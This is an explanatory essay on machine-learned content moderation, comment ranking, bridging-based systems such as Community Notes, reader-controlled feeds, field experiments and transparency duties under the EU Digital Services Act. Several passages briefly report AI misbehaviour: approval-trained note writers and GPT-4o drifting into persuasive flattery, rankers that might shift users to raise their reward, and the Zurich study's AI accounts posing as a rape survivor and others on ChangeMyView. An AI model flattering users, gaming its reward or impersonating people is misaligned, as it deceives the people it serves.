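Policies can change faster than reviewers can produce new labels. One solution is to train a model to follow whatever policy it receives. OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model's training began with reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with correct human judgements. A forum can supply its own rules and revise them without retraining the model.

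In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, gpt-oss-safeguard did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking when it had to apply several policies at once. But TechInformed notes that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may need too much computing power and time to run on everything. Reversing one rule in the policy and checking whether the verdicts reverse would be a useful test of whether the model is following the policy or relying on what it learned in training.

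A clearer policy may not resolve disagreement between reviewers. If six out of ten reviewers would remove a comment, the usual label is "violation", and the model maximises its reward by always predicting the majority verdict. A better reward would have the model estimate the probability that a reviewer would remove the comment, then penalise the squared difference between that estimate and one randomly chosen reviewer's verdict, counted as 1 for removal and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 100% would then incur an average penalty of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for an estimate of 60%. The model would learn to estimate how divided reviewers are, and a platform could send the most divisive cases to a person.

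### Acting over a conversation

Moderation that labels single posts sometimes acts too late. An insult that breaks the rules may follow twenty comments that didn't, and by then the discussion is hard to rescue. A moderator who watches the whole thread can warn people, slow down replies or lock the thread, but must decide when to act. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) notes that failing to step in risks escalation, while stepping in unnecessarily can increase toxicity.

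The reward therefore needs a cost for each action. Suppose a personal attack costs 10 and locking a thread costs 3, because some good replies never appear. A warning costs 0.5 and prevents three attacks in ten. The expected costs are:

| Chance of an attack | Wait | Warn | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

With these numbers, the best choice is to wait at 10%, warn at 20% and lock at 50%. If the designers counted only attacks, the best policy would be to lock every thread as soon as it opened. Counting only attacks is an easy mistake, because the data include attacks but not the replies people would have written if a thread had stayed open.

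*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes an early test of warnings on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. A tool trained with supervised learning on moderators' past removals estimated the risk of hostility while people drafted replies. In tense conversations, people spent 9% longer on their drafts when they saw the warnings, and the estimated risk tended to fall slightly as they wrote instead of rising.

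Only 47 people completed the first phase and 14 the second, so the evidence is limited. The study also used the tool's own model to measure risk. One participant said, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange", which may have made the reply kinder or may only have kept the software from flagging it. The main complaint was false alarms, which 61.7% of participants called a common problem.

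In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) tried to reduce false alarms by separating the estimate of risk from the decision to act. They first had nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and raise an alarm if they expected a personal attack. By their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of the calm conversations, compared with 36.2% for the best existing model. They were especially good at not raising an alarm when a tense moment was about to pass.

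To imitate this, the researchers' system generates ten possible next replies whenever the risk looks high. If at least eight seem calm, it waits for the real reply before deciding. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of calm conversations, but the share of hostile conversations the system caught also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%. Overall accuracy didn't change.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. Half of the conversations in the test data ended in one. In a forum where only 50 of 1,000 conversations turn hostile, the new method would avoid about 72 false alarms and miss about four more attacks, which many moderators would accept. However, raising the old model's alarm threshold provides some of the same benefit. With the threshold set so that false alarms were as rare as with the new method, the old model caught 66.8% of the hostile conversations, slightly fewer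 than the new method did.

### Agents that learn when to speak

No published system appears to have used reinforcement learning to decide when to warn people, slow down replies or lock threads on a live public forum. Kim and colleagues suggest a learned policy as future work. The closest recent work concerns facilitators, which join a conversation to help it progress.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated facilitator for text chats between three people. After each message, it decides whether to speak and what to say. Training changes a written playbook of rules and leaves the facilitator's language model fixed. The system proposes new rules based on 432 earlier conversations and participants' feedback on them. A second language model compares the actions these rules produce with those from the previous playbook, and the system drops rules that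 repeatedly do harm. This is trial and error with a score, but unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the second model rates each action before anyone has reacted to it.

In 462 live conversations with the new facilitator, people reported feeling safer and less angry than in earlier conversations, where the researchers had written the facilitators' prompts. The new facilitator also spoke about 25% less often. The two sets of conversations took place at different times, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results. Participants also discussed set tasks in small groups, which is much easier to manage than a public argument.

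Knowing when to stay silent is hard for models without such training. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed short excerpts from discussions to ten social scientists and six open language models. The social scientists usually preferred not to intervene, while the models were much more inclined to, often to praise comments in discussions that were going well. In a second test, the models had to predict when a real facilitator had spoken. Some predicted an intervention almost every time and others almost never. A small classifier trained on the task was more consistent, but the facilitator had stayed silent at about 60% of the points where it predicted an intervention. The right answer is also uncertain, since the ten social scientists often disagreed with one another.

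An agent that learns by trial and error on a live forum would make many of its mistakes on real people, so simulation is an obvious place to start. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) compares bans, standard warnings and personalised warnings on users played by language models. A simulator can replay the same conversation with and without a warning, which a live forum cannot do. But an agent trained this way would learn what works on language models, and people may be harder to persuade. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talked with real users who had posted toxic comments. In one analysis, the change in users' toxicity did not differ significantly between those who showed signs of reflection during the chat and those who did not.

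## Ranking discussions for civility, accuracy or agreement

Warnings and locked threads deal with one conversation at a time. A platform can also change what its ranker optimises, so that fewer people see hostile or false comments. Researchers have tried adding a penalty for harm to an existing ranker, favouring comments that opposing groups both approve of, and asking readers what they want to see. These methods all rely on a new score, which can fail in the same ways as votes or reading time.

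### Adding a cost for harm

Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Consequential ranking algorithms and long-term welfare*, used reinforcement learning to reduce the harm that rankings can do over time. Their method starts with a ranker that a platform already has, whatever its purpose. The designers then define a cost to welfare, such as the amount of incivility near the top of the page, and train a new ranker to minimise

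expected cost + λ × divergence from the original ranker

Both terms cover a whole sequence of rankings, from a thread's first comment to its last. The divergence measures how differently the two rankers behave, and it is zero if they assign the same probability as each other to every order. A large λ penalises departures heavily, so the new ranker stays close to the old one.

For a single ranking, the best solution has a simple form. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original ranker shows order y, p(y) the probability that the new one does, and c(y) the cost of that order. The objective is then

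Σ p(y) c(y) + λ Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

Moving the cost inside the logarithm gives

λ Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / ( p₀(y) e^(−c(y)/λ) ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is λ times the divergence between the new ranker and one whose probabilities are proportional to p₀(y) e^(−c(y)/λ). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two rankers match. The best ranker therefore multiplies each order's original probability by exp(−cost/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Some of the paper's equations leave out λ, but its sampling procedure includes it.)

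Suppose the original ranker is equally likely to show two orders, with costs of 0.2 and 0.8, and λ is 0.3. The multipliers are 0.51 and 0.07, so the probabilities become about 88% and 12%, and the expected cost falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Always showing the lower-cost order would reduce the expected cost to 0.20, but the larger departure from the original ranker would raise the objective from 0.37 to 0.41.

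How often the new ranker shows an order also depends on how often the original ranker showed it. If the original had shown the worse-scoring order 90% of the time, the new ranker would still show it 55% of the time.

Over a sequence of rankings, the cost of an order also includes the later costs it is likely to lead to. Suppose order A puts a mildly rude comment first, which has a cost of 0.3 now and starts a quarrel with a cost of 0.5 later. Order B has a cost of 0.4 now and 0.1 later. If the original ranker has no preference and λ is again 0.3, a ranker that counts only the current page's cost will choose A 58% of the time, while one that also counts later costs will choose it 27% of the time.

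Tabibian and colleagues tested this kind of planning in a simulation where some posts were much more likely than others to be misinformation, and some spread much faster. As they lowered λ, misinformation became rarer among the fast-spreading posts in the top three places than among the slow ones.

The exact solution is hard to use because it requires drawing many rankings from the original ranker and reweighting them, which takes too long if that ranker rarely produces low-cost orders. Tabibian and colleagues therefore also trained a Plackett–Luce ranker with a policy gradient method, the same combination that Yahoo's patent uses.

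### A replay of Reddit's politics forum

The data came from 3,173 posts on Reddit's politics forum, with 68,016 comments. The ranker trained on 1,973 of these posts and was tested on the other 1,200. It reordered the ten most recent comments each time a new one arrived. In one test it aimed to minimise the incivility of the top six comments, and in another it aimed to minimise their unreliability. It reduced these by up to 30% with little change to the original order.

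That original order put the newest comments first, so the test shows that a ranker can demote uncivil comments without disrupting a chronological page much. Replacing an engagement ranker could be harder, because engagement rankers will tend to put rude comments at the top if those comments attract replies.

The comments also came from old threads, so the new order could not affect what people wrote. Tabibian and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative, because earlier studies found that people are more likely to post uncivil comments after seeing others do so. That is plausible, but replaying old threads can't test it. Planning ahead also has no benefit in a replay, because the order of comments can't change which comments come later. The best policy is therefore to treat every page as a separate one-step problem.

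In the published version, *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms* (Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), the ranker balanced civility and recency better than a simpler rule with a hand-set penalty for uncivil comments. For the same reason, this advantage can't have come from anticipating consequences.

The incivility scores were crude because the software based them on how negative a comment's words were. It gave "i blame the evil KOCH BROTHERS!" the maximum score of 1.0, but gave only 0.4 to a comment telling someone to shut up and die, and 0.1 to one that called a person's ideas bigoted and stupid. A ranker trained on this score would demote comments describing terrible experiences and promote calmly worded insults. Rude commenters could also avoid the penalty by choosing different words.

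The unreliability score used fact-checkers' verdicts on the websites that a comment linked to, so a false claim without a link counted as harmless. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that designers can measure only a proxy for welfare, and that the method's success depends on how good the proxy is.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking does not require a definition of civility. It favours content that people on different sides approve of, on the theory that such content is less likely to attack either side. Suppose 80 readers of an article belong to group A and 20 to group B, and they vote on three comments:

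| Comment | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Total approvals | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke at group B's expense | 72 (90%) | 1 (5%) | 73 | 5% |
| A message thanking everyone | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 70% |
| A correction of a wrong figure | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 60 | 60% |

A majority count ranks the joke first, but it comes last under a simple bridging rule, which ranks each comment by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less.

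The same rule ranks the thank-you message above the correction, although the message contains no information. Cross-group approval shows that a comment hasn't offended either side, and bland comments rarely offend anyone.

Bridging also gives small groups a veto. If the corrected figure embarrasses group B, the correction's 12 supporters in that group may withdraw their approval. Its total approvals would fall only from 60 to 48, but its bridging score would fall from 60% to zero. This is a serious problem if the goal is accuracy, because some true statements are unwelcome to one side.

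The rule is harder to manipulate than a vote count, but it can still be manipulated. To lift the joke above the correction, its supporters would need 28 extra accounts that the system treats as members of group B. If the system infers membership from past votes, those accounts must first vote as group B does for some time.

Someone must also choose which divide the ranking should bridge. If the groups are supporters of two political parties, a comment that insults immigrants will rank highly as long as both groups like it.

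### Community Notes and its AI writers

Community Notes, the best-known bridging system, adds context to misleading posts on X. Contributors write notes and rate one another's work, and X shows a note to everyone if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In its basic form, the scoring method predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general baseline, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, and fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note only if iₙ is high enough. The software estimates all these values from the ratings, so nobody has to label raters by viewpoint.

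Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other find a note helpful, its iₙ is 0.2 and its fₙ is 0.4. If 70% of both sides find another note helpful, its iₙ is 0.4 and its fₙ is zero. If nine in ten raters came from the side that liked the first note, 82% of all raters would find that note helpful, but its iₙ would still be about 0.2.

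The ratings can also train language models to write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback, in which a reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a draft. These predictions would be more informative than a single predicted bridging score, because a draft that one side finds insulting needs different changes from one that everyone finds confusing.

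*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a working system with two writing models. One is a version of Grok trained further on information about what people had previously found helpful. It can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading. Four filters are then meant to remove drafts that are unlikely to succeed. One filter is a model trained on Community Notes data to predict whether people will rate a note helpful. Another compares each draft with 100 recent notes that people rated helpful and 100 that failed.

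Filtering makes better use of raters' time, but it could also steer the system away from contested subjects. Suppose notes on political claims each have a 30% chance of approval, while notes identifying old photographs each have a 90% chance. A filter with a 50% threshold would discard all the political notes, including the three in ten that would have been approved.

A writer trained to win approval may also learn to be persuasive rather than accurate. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. People with opposing views are harder to please at once, which should reduce partisan flattery. But both sides can share a misconception, and a confident note with plausible sources may satisfy raters who don't check them.

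### Letting readers choose the values

Another approach is to let each reader choose the goal. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, collected 145 values from six existing lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a survey of what Reddit communities care about. They removed values that software couldn't identify in a single post, then merged those that tended to occur together, which left 78. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, and a browser extension reorders the reader's X feed according to the values they want to see more or less of.

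Kolluri and colleagues compared the model's ratings for 12 of the values with human judgements. The model correctly identified whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% across values. Its ratings were closer to the average human rating than individual annotators' ratings were, so some of its errors reflect disagreement among people. In studies with 12 and 257 participants, the full library helped people express what they wanted more precisely than a single list of values did.

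Scoring posts individually doesn't work for some goals. Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out diversity of content because it is a property of a whole feed, not of a single post, so a reader could choose ten worthwhile values and still get twenty posts that make the same point.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The reader gives each value a weight, and the system scores posts by combining these weights with a language model's labels for the values each post expresses. The method resembles a weighted engagement score, except that readers set the weights and the labels replace people's reactions to a post. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell their chosen feed from X's own in a blind comparison, but this became harder as they combined more values.

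Being able to recognise a feed doesn't show that it is good for the reader or anyone else. The labels are also easy to exploit, because they depend on what a post expresses, not whether its author is sincere. For example, an appeal for a fake charity may strongly express caring.

Readers' choices can also make a feed more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets each person most wanted to see, the feeds contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other side.

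### Surveys and feed controls

Controls work only if people use them, and many forget they exist. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested Compass, a system that prompts people while they watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest adding a preference to avoid them. It also asks about videos when it can't tell whether they match a preference.

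In a very small ten-day study, fifteen people used either Compass or a version in which they had to state their preferences and start any changes themselves. Compass users adjusted their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of Compass feeds and 20.3% of the other group's feeds.

Compass steers YouTube's recommendations on the viewer's behalf, partly by simulating the behaviour of an interested viewer. This works because YouTube treats engagement as a sign of interest. It would stop working if YouTube learned to ignore the simulated behaviour, although Compass also adds and removes videos directly.

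Platforms can ask people directly, as Facebook does with a short survey it shows some viewers after a Reel. Meta weights the answers to correct for who receives the survey and who responds. Social Media Today reports Meta's claim that the alignment of its recommendations with users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%, but doesn't explain what these percentages measure. If they come from the same surveys Meta used to improve its system, some increase is expected, because training on a measure usually improves it.

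Surveys are harder for outsiders to manipulate than likes, since Meta chooses whom to ask. But they still favour material that people enjoy or feel they ought to enjoy, and answers given right after watching a video can't show whether it was true.

In October 2026, Meta introduced "Your algorithm", which lets Facebook users manage a list of topics for their feeds and Reels. They can also explain in their own words what they liked or disliked about a post, and the recommendations change during the same session. Meta's announcement includes no results. Meta says the system combines these requests with what it has inferred from users' behaviour, so users can't easily tell how much weight a request carries when it conflicts with what they usually watch.

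These controls address the complaint that a feed doesn't suit its reader, but they do less for other people the content may harm. Someone who enjoys posts that ridicule a minority can ask for more of them, and a system that follows the reader's stated preferences perfectly will show more of them.

### Moving hostile posts in real feeds

Field experiments provide better evidence than replays because people see the new rankings in their own feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

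The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the new rankings in place for the last seven. In one group, a browser extension moved hostile posts further down, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. By the end, this group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 4.1. Another group, which saw more hostile posts, became 2.5 degrees colder.

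The effects on mood were brief. In surveys shown in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts in this preprint. But according to ScienceBlog's coverage of the final study, published in *Science*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they engaged with what they saw at slightly higher rates. A platform that showed fewer hostile posts might therefore lose a little engagement.

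The list of features also involves political judgements. Opposition to bipartisanship can be a threat to democracy, but it can also be a refusal to compromise on principle. Requiring four features protects most posts of the second kind, but it leaves open who should write the list. A campaigner who knew the threshold could also stay below it by including only three features in a post.

### Five rankers over six months

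*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. The analysis covered 9,386 people who used a browser extension around the 2024 US election. About 2,700 kept their usual feeds, and the rest each received one of five rankers. None of the rankers learned a policy by reinforcement learning. Some came from a competition in which experts judged researchers' ideas.

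The main outcome was affective polarisation, which combined how people felt about each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other side. The table gives the significant changes in standard deviations:

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
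| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of liberals or conservatives | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

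All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and the combined reduction was 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarised than one with an ordinary feed about 50.8% of the time.

The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the average rise in US polarisation over about two and a half years. But part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which is less clearly an improvement than feeling warmer towards opponents.

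The polarisation result isn't completely secure. Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would still be about 40%. The study found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

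The experiment also provides little direct evidence for ranking by cross-party approval. In the first two rankers, "bridging" means a constructive tone, which Google's Perspective software detected. Diverse Approval is closer to the vote table above, but it used a language model's predictions instead of real votes. Its effect on polarisation was not significant, and it reduced the time people spent on X.

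Across all five rankers, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms don't always have to choose between social benefits and business. The rise on X is notable because X was presumably already trying to hold people's attention. The rise also fits the earlier finding that X's users often didn't want the political posts it ranked highly.

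On average, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media with the new feeds, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, but it didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. A platform that judged Add News by satisfaction rather than polarisation would probably remove it instead of keeping it.

This experiment and the one by Piccardi and colleagues could not show how writers would respond to a new ranking, and platforms' own trials have the same limitation. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, since creators would have a reason to post more constructively. But creators would also have a reason to imitate whatever the software rewards. For example, Perspective's bridging qualities include personal stories, which people can invent, and people could satisfy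 Li and Gao's gate by provoking replies.

### Civility and readers' well-being

Even an accurate civility score may be a poor proxy for what is good for readers. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. For some of them, a browser extension hid posts and comments with toxicity scores above 0.33. After six weeks, these people's symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

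Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause wasn't simply a shorter or disrupted feed. The strongest clue to the cause is that loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations when toxic posts were hidden. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives, because they show what friends and political allies are arguing about. Most of the hidden toxic political posts with an identifiable side came from the user's own side.

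This result and Piccardi and colleagues' finding that fewer hostile posts left people less angry can both be true, because someone can feel calmer while scrolling and still feel more isolated after six weeks. Piccardi and colleagues also moved posts down instead of hiding them, dealt only with political hostility and found no lasting change in mood.

The harm may also depend on the setting. The estimated effect was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit. Comment sections under news articles are more like Reddit, since most commenters are strangers discussing a topic. With only 664 participants, though, comparisons between these groups are imprecise.

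Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic content and letting readers decide whether to look, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions. They don't conclude that platforms should leave toxic content alone, and they cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes. A ranker that optimised only for its readers' mental health would not account for that benefit, because the victims may never use the platform.

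## Who sets the objective and who can check it

A ranker can serve its readers well and still harm people who never visit the site, so whoever chooses the reward also decides whose interests the ranker is trained to serve. On most platforms a few employees make that choice. Readers, commenters and volunteer moderators rarely hear about it, and they have few ways to find out what the system optimises for.

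### Choosing the reward

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that the operator of a learning system should write down what the system optimises and why, and keep the document up to date. They regard the choice of reward as political, because different rewards put different people at risk.

A Reward Report has six parts, which cover who runs the system, what the optimisation is for, whom it affects, how it works, and how the operator tests it and will maintain it. Companies rarely answer some of these questions in public, such as which measures staff watch but leave out of the reward and why, how people can contest a decision, and what would trigger a review.

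Companies already publish model cards, which describe a trained model and its test results at one date. Yahoo's comment ranker received new weights every hour, so a model card for it could be out of date within an hour. Model cards also don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it or what evidence would change their minds.

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, and a comment ranker has all of them. Control feedback means the system's choice depends on the current situation, such as the votes so far. Behaviour feedback means results change the policy, as in Yahoo's hourly retraining. Exogenous feedback means the world outside the system adapts to it, for example when commenters learn to write whatever ranks well. Designers can't fully specify exogenous feedback in advance, so the report needs a changelog where they record what happened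 and how they responded.

For a comment ranker rewarded with dwell time, some of the entries might look like this:

| Part of the report | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Show comments that readers find worth reading; plan one page view ahead |
| Reward | Seconds spent on the comments, up to a limit of 300 |
| Measures outside the reward | Share of top-ten comments that moderators later remove; monthly reader survey |
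| Known failures | Quarrels and long comments hold attention; some readers leave the page open |
| Recourse | Commenters can ask a moderator to check a demotion |
| Review triggers | Removed share passes 2%, or survey scores fall two months running |
| Changelog, May 12 | Reading time up 6%, removed share up from 1% to 3%. Added a toxicity penalty of 20 seconds per unit. Expect reading time to fall by 2% |

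The changelog is the most useful part for an outsider because it contains a dated prediction. If reading time falls by 10% instead, or moderators still remove 3% of the top comments, the team has a discrepancy to explain in its next entry. The log also records the staff's decision that one unit of toxicity offsets 20 seconds of reading, which might otherwise appear only in a configuration file.

Few organisations seem to use Reward Reports. The published examples come from the researchers who proposed the format, and cover the film recommender MovieLens, the game-playing system MuZero, a traffic-control project and BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot whose designers helped with the report. No discussion platform appears to have published one for its comment ranker. Companies have a reason not to publish, since competitors and anyone planning a lawsuit could use a list of known failures.

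*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper from the same group, accepts that the reports would probably have to become part of a certification procedure. It suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework could refer to them. Certification might get platforms to complete the reports, but an inspector would still need the platform's data to check whether the answers were true.

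### Experimenting on readers

Yahoo's ranker drew the order of comments at random, so two people who opened the same article at the same moment could see different comments at the top. Neither would have known that the page was partly a test. Platforms usually treat acceptance of their terms of service as consent to such tests, although hardly anyone reads them.

One can reasonably argue that exploration needs no further consent. Readers have to see the comments in some order, and if nobody knows which of two orders is better, choosing at random is no worse on average than giving everyone the same one. The loss in reading time can also be small. Suppose readers stay for 60 seconds with the best order found so far and 45 seconds with a random one. If one page view in ten gets a random order, the average falls by only 1.5 seconds.

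But that figure measures the platform's loss, which may differ from the reader's. Under an article about suicide, a random order could put a cruel comment at the top. A vulnerable reader might spend longer on the page because of it, and the extra time would count as a success in the experiment.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook researchers left some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the users' own posts became more or less cheerful. The effect was tiny, but the study's publication in 2014 caused an outcry, largely because the researchers had treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

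A 2025 controversy involved AI agents that wrote comments rather than ranked them. Over several months, researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum, to test how persuasive the comments were. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, another model estimated each person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history to help tailor the comments to them.

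The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, and that they had checked every comment before posting it. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. In a draft, they had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones.

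A ranker that explores does not deceive people in this way, since the comments still come from the people whose names are on them. Neither case involves meaningful consent, and the ChangeMyView moderators objected as much on behalf of the community as of the individuals. A facilitator that learned by trial and error when to speak on a live forum would raise both problems, because it would write in people's conversations and experiment on their reactions.

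Asking readers' permission before every change in the order of comments would be impractical, but a platform could tell them that the order varies and let them choose a fixed one. It could also limit how far random changes can move a comment, and turn off exploration under articles about suicide or an attack in progress. Letting people opt out biases the data if those who opt out differ from those who stay. For example, if the readers who most dislike quarrels choose the fixed order, the ranker will learn only from the remaining readers and may overestimate how much readers in general like quarrels.

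Full consent is possible when the experiment is small enough. The researchers who reordered people's feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit recruited volunteers. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, but a platform testing a risky change could start with them.

### What published code reveals

X's published code and weights let outsiders check some claims about its feed. They can see which reactions count, how much a reply is worth compared with a like, and whether the 2023 version favoured paying subscribers. They can also use the weights to test proposed changes, as researchers did when they rebuilt the 2023 algorithm.

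They still can't reproduce a real feed without the trained models. Without the training data, they would also struggle to find out why a model makes particular mistakes, such as predicting too many reports for posts in a minority dialect. Nobody outside the company can confirm that its servers run the published version, or tell which of several trial versions a given user has.

Suppose X publishes a reply weight of 5 and raises it to 10 the following week. Post B from the earlier comparison, which the reader has a 3% chance of answering, would rise in score from 0.165 to 0.315, but the published code would not show the change. According to Social Media Today, X promised in 2023 to keep its published code up to date but did not do so until it released a new version in January 2026.

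Code is even less informative for a learning policy. A description of Yahoo's ranker would fit on a page, but its behaviour depended on 190 weights that changed every hour. An auditor with a saved set of weights and the features of the comments on a page could recalculate how likely each order was. The auditor could also raise one comment's toxicity score, keep everything else the same, and see whether the comment moved up. For a system like this, the reward, the saved weights and a log of changes would be more useful to an auditor than the code.

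Publishing everything would also help spammers, as X has argued. The alternative is to give regulators and approved researchers confidential access, as European law now does.

### The duties in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Some of its rules apply to platforms generally. As Peers (2026) explains, stricter ones apply to "very large" platforms, which about 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, use each month. These duties matter most for ranking:

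| Article | Duty | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give users reasons for removing or demoting their content | All hosting services |
| 20 and 21 | Handle complaints, and cooperate with outside bodies that settle disputes | Platforms, except small firms |
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of recommender systems, and any options for changing them | Platforms, except small firms |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and reduce them | Very large platforms |
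| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Very large platforms |
| 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms |
| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data | Very large platforms |

Article 27, "Recommender system transparency", requires a platform to name the most significant criteria in its terms and conditions and explain their relative importance. A sentence such as "we rank comments by how long we expect them to hold readers, judging mainly by votes and age" might well be enough. The article doesn't require code, exact weights or a record of changes.

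Article 38 also doesn't restrict what a ranker optimises. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess someone, for example to predict their interests. Yahoo's ranker optimised only for reading time and used no information about the individual reader, so a very large platform could probably offer a similar ranker as its option without profiling. Readers who choose that option may still get comments ranked for engagement.

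The right to appeal has a similar gap. It covers only restrictions that a platform imposes because content is illegal or breaks its rules. If Facebook demotes a comment as probable spam, the author should get a reason and can complain. If the system ranks the same comment 4,000th because it predicts few reactions, the author has no decision to appeal, although the effect is the same.

Systemic risks under Article 34 include harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems affect these risks, and Article 35 lists changing those systems as a possible remedy. But each company writes its own assessment. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports had assessed the AI chatbot Grok as a risk, although X had built it into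 the platform. Users then used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. A company that wrote its own Reward Report could leave things out in the same way.

Article 40 may be the most useful provision for outside checking. Regulators can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Under paragraph 12, researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Further rules that let approved researchers apply for non-public data came into force on October 29, 2025, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. A researcher could ask which orders of comments a platform showed and how long people stayed. Records over a long enough period might let researchers test whether a real recommender changes its users to raise its reward,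 which so far only simulations have shown.

### Enforcement at X, Meta and TikTok

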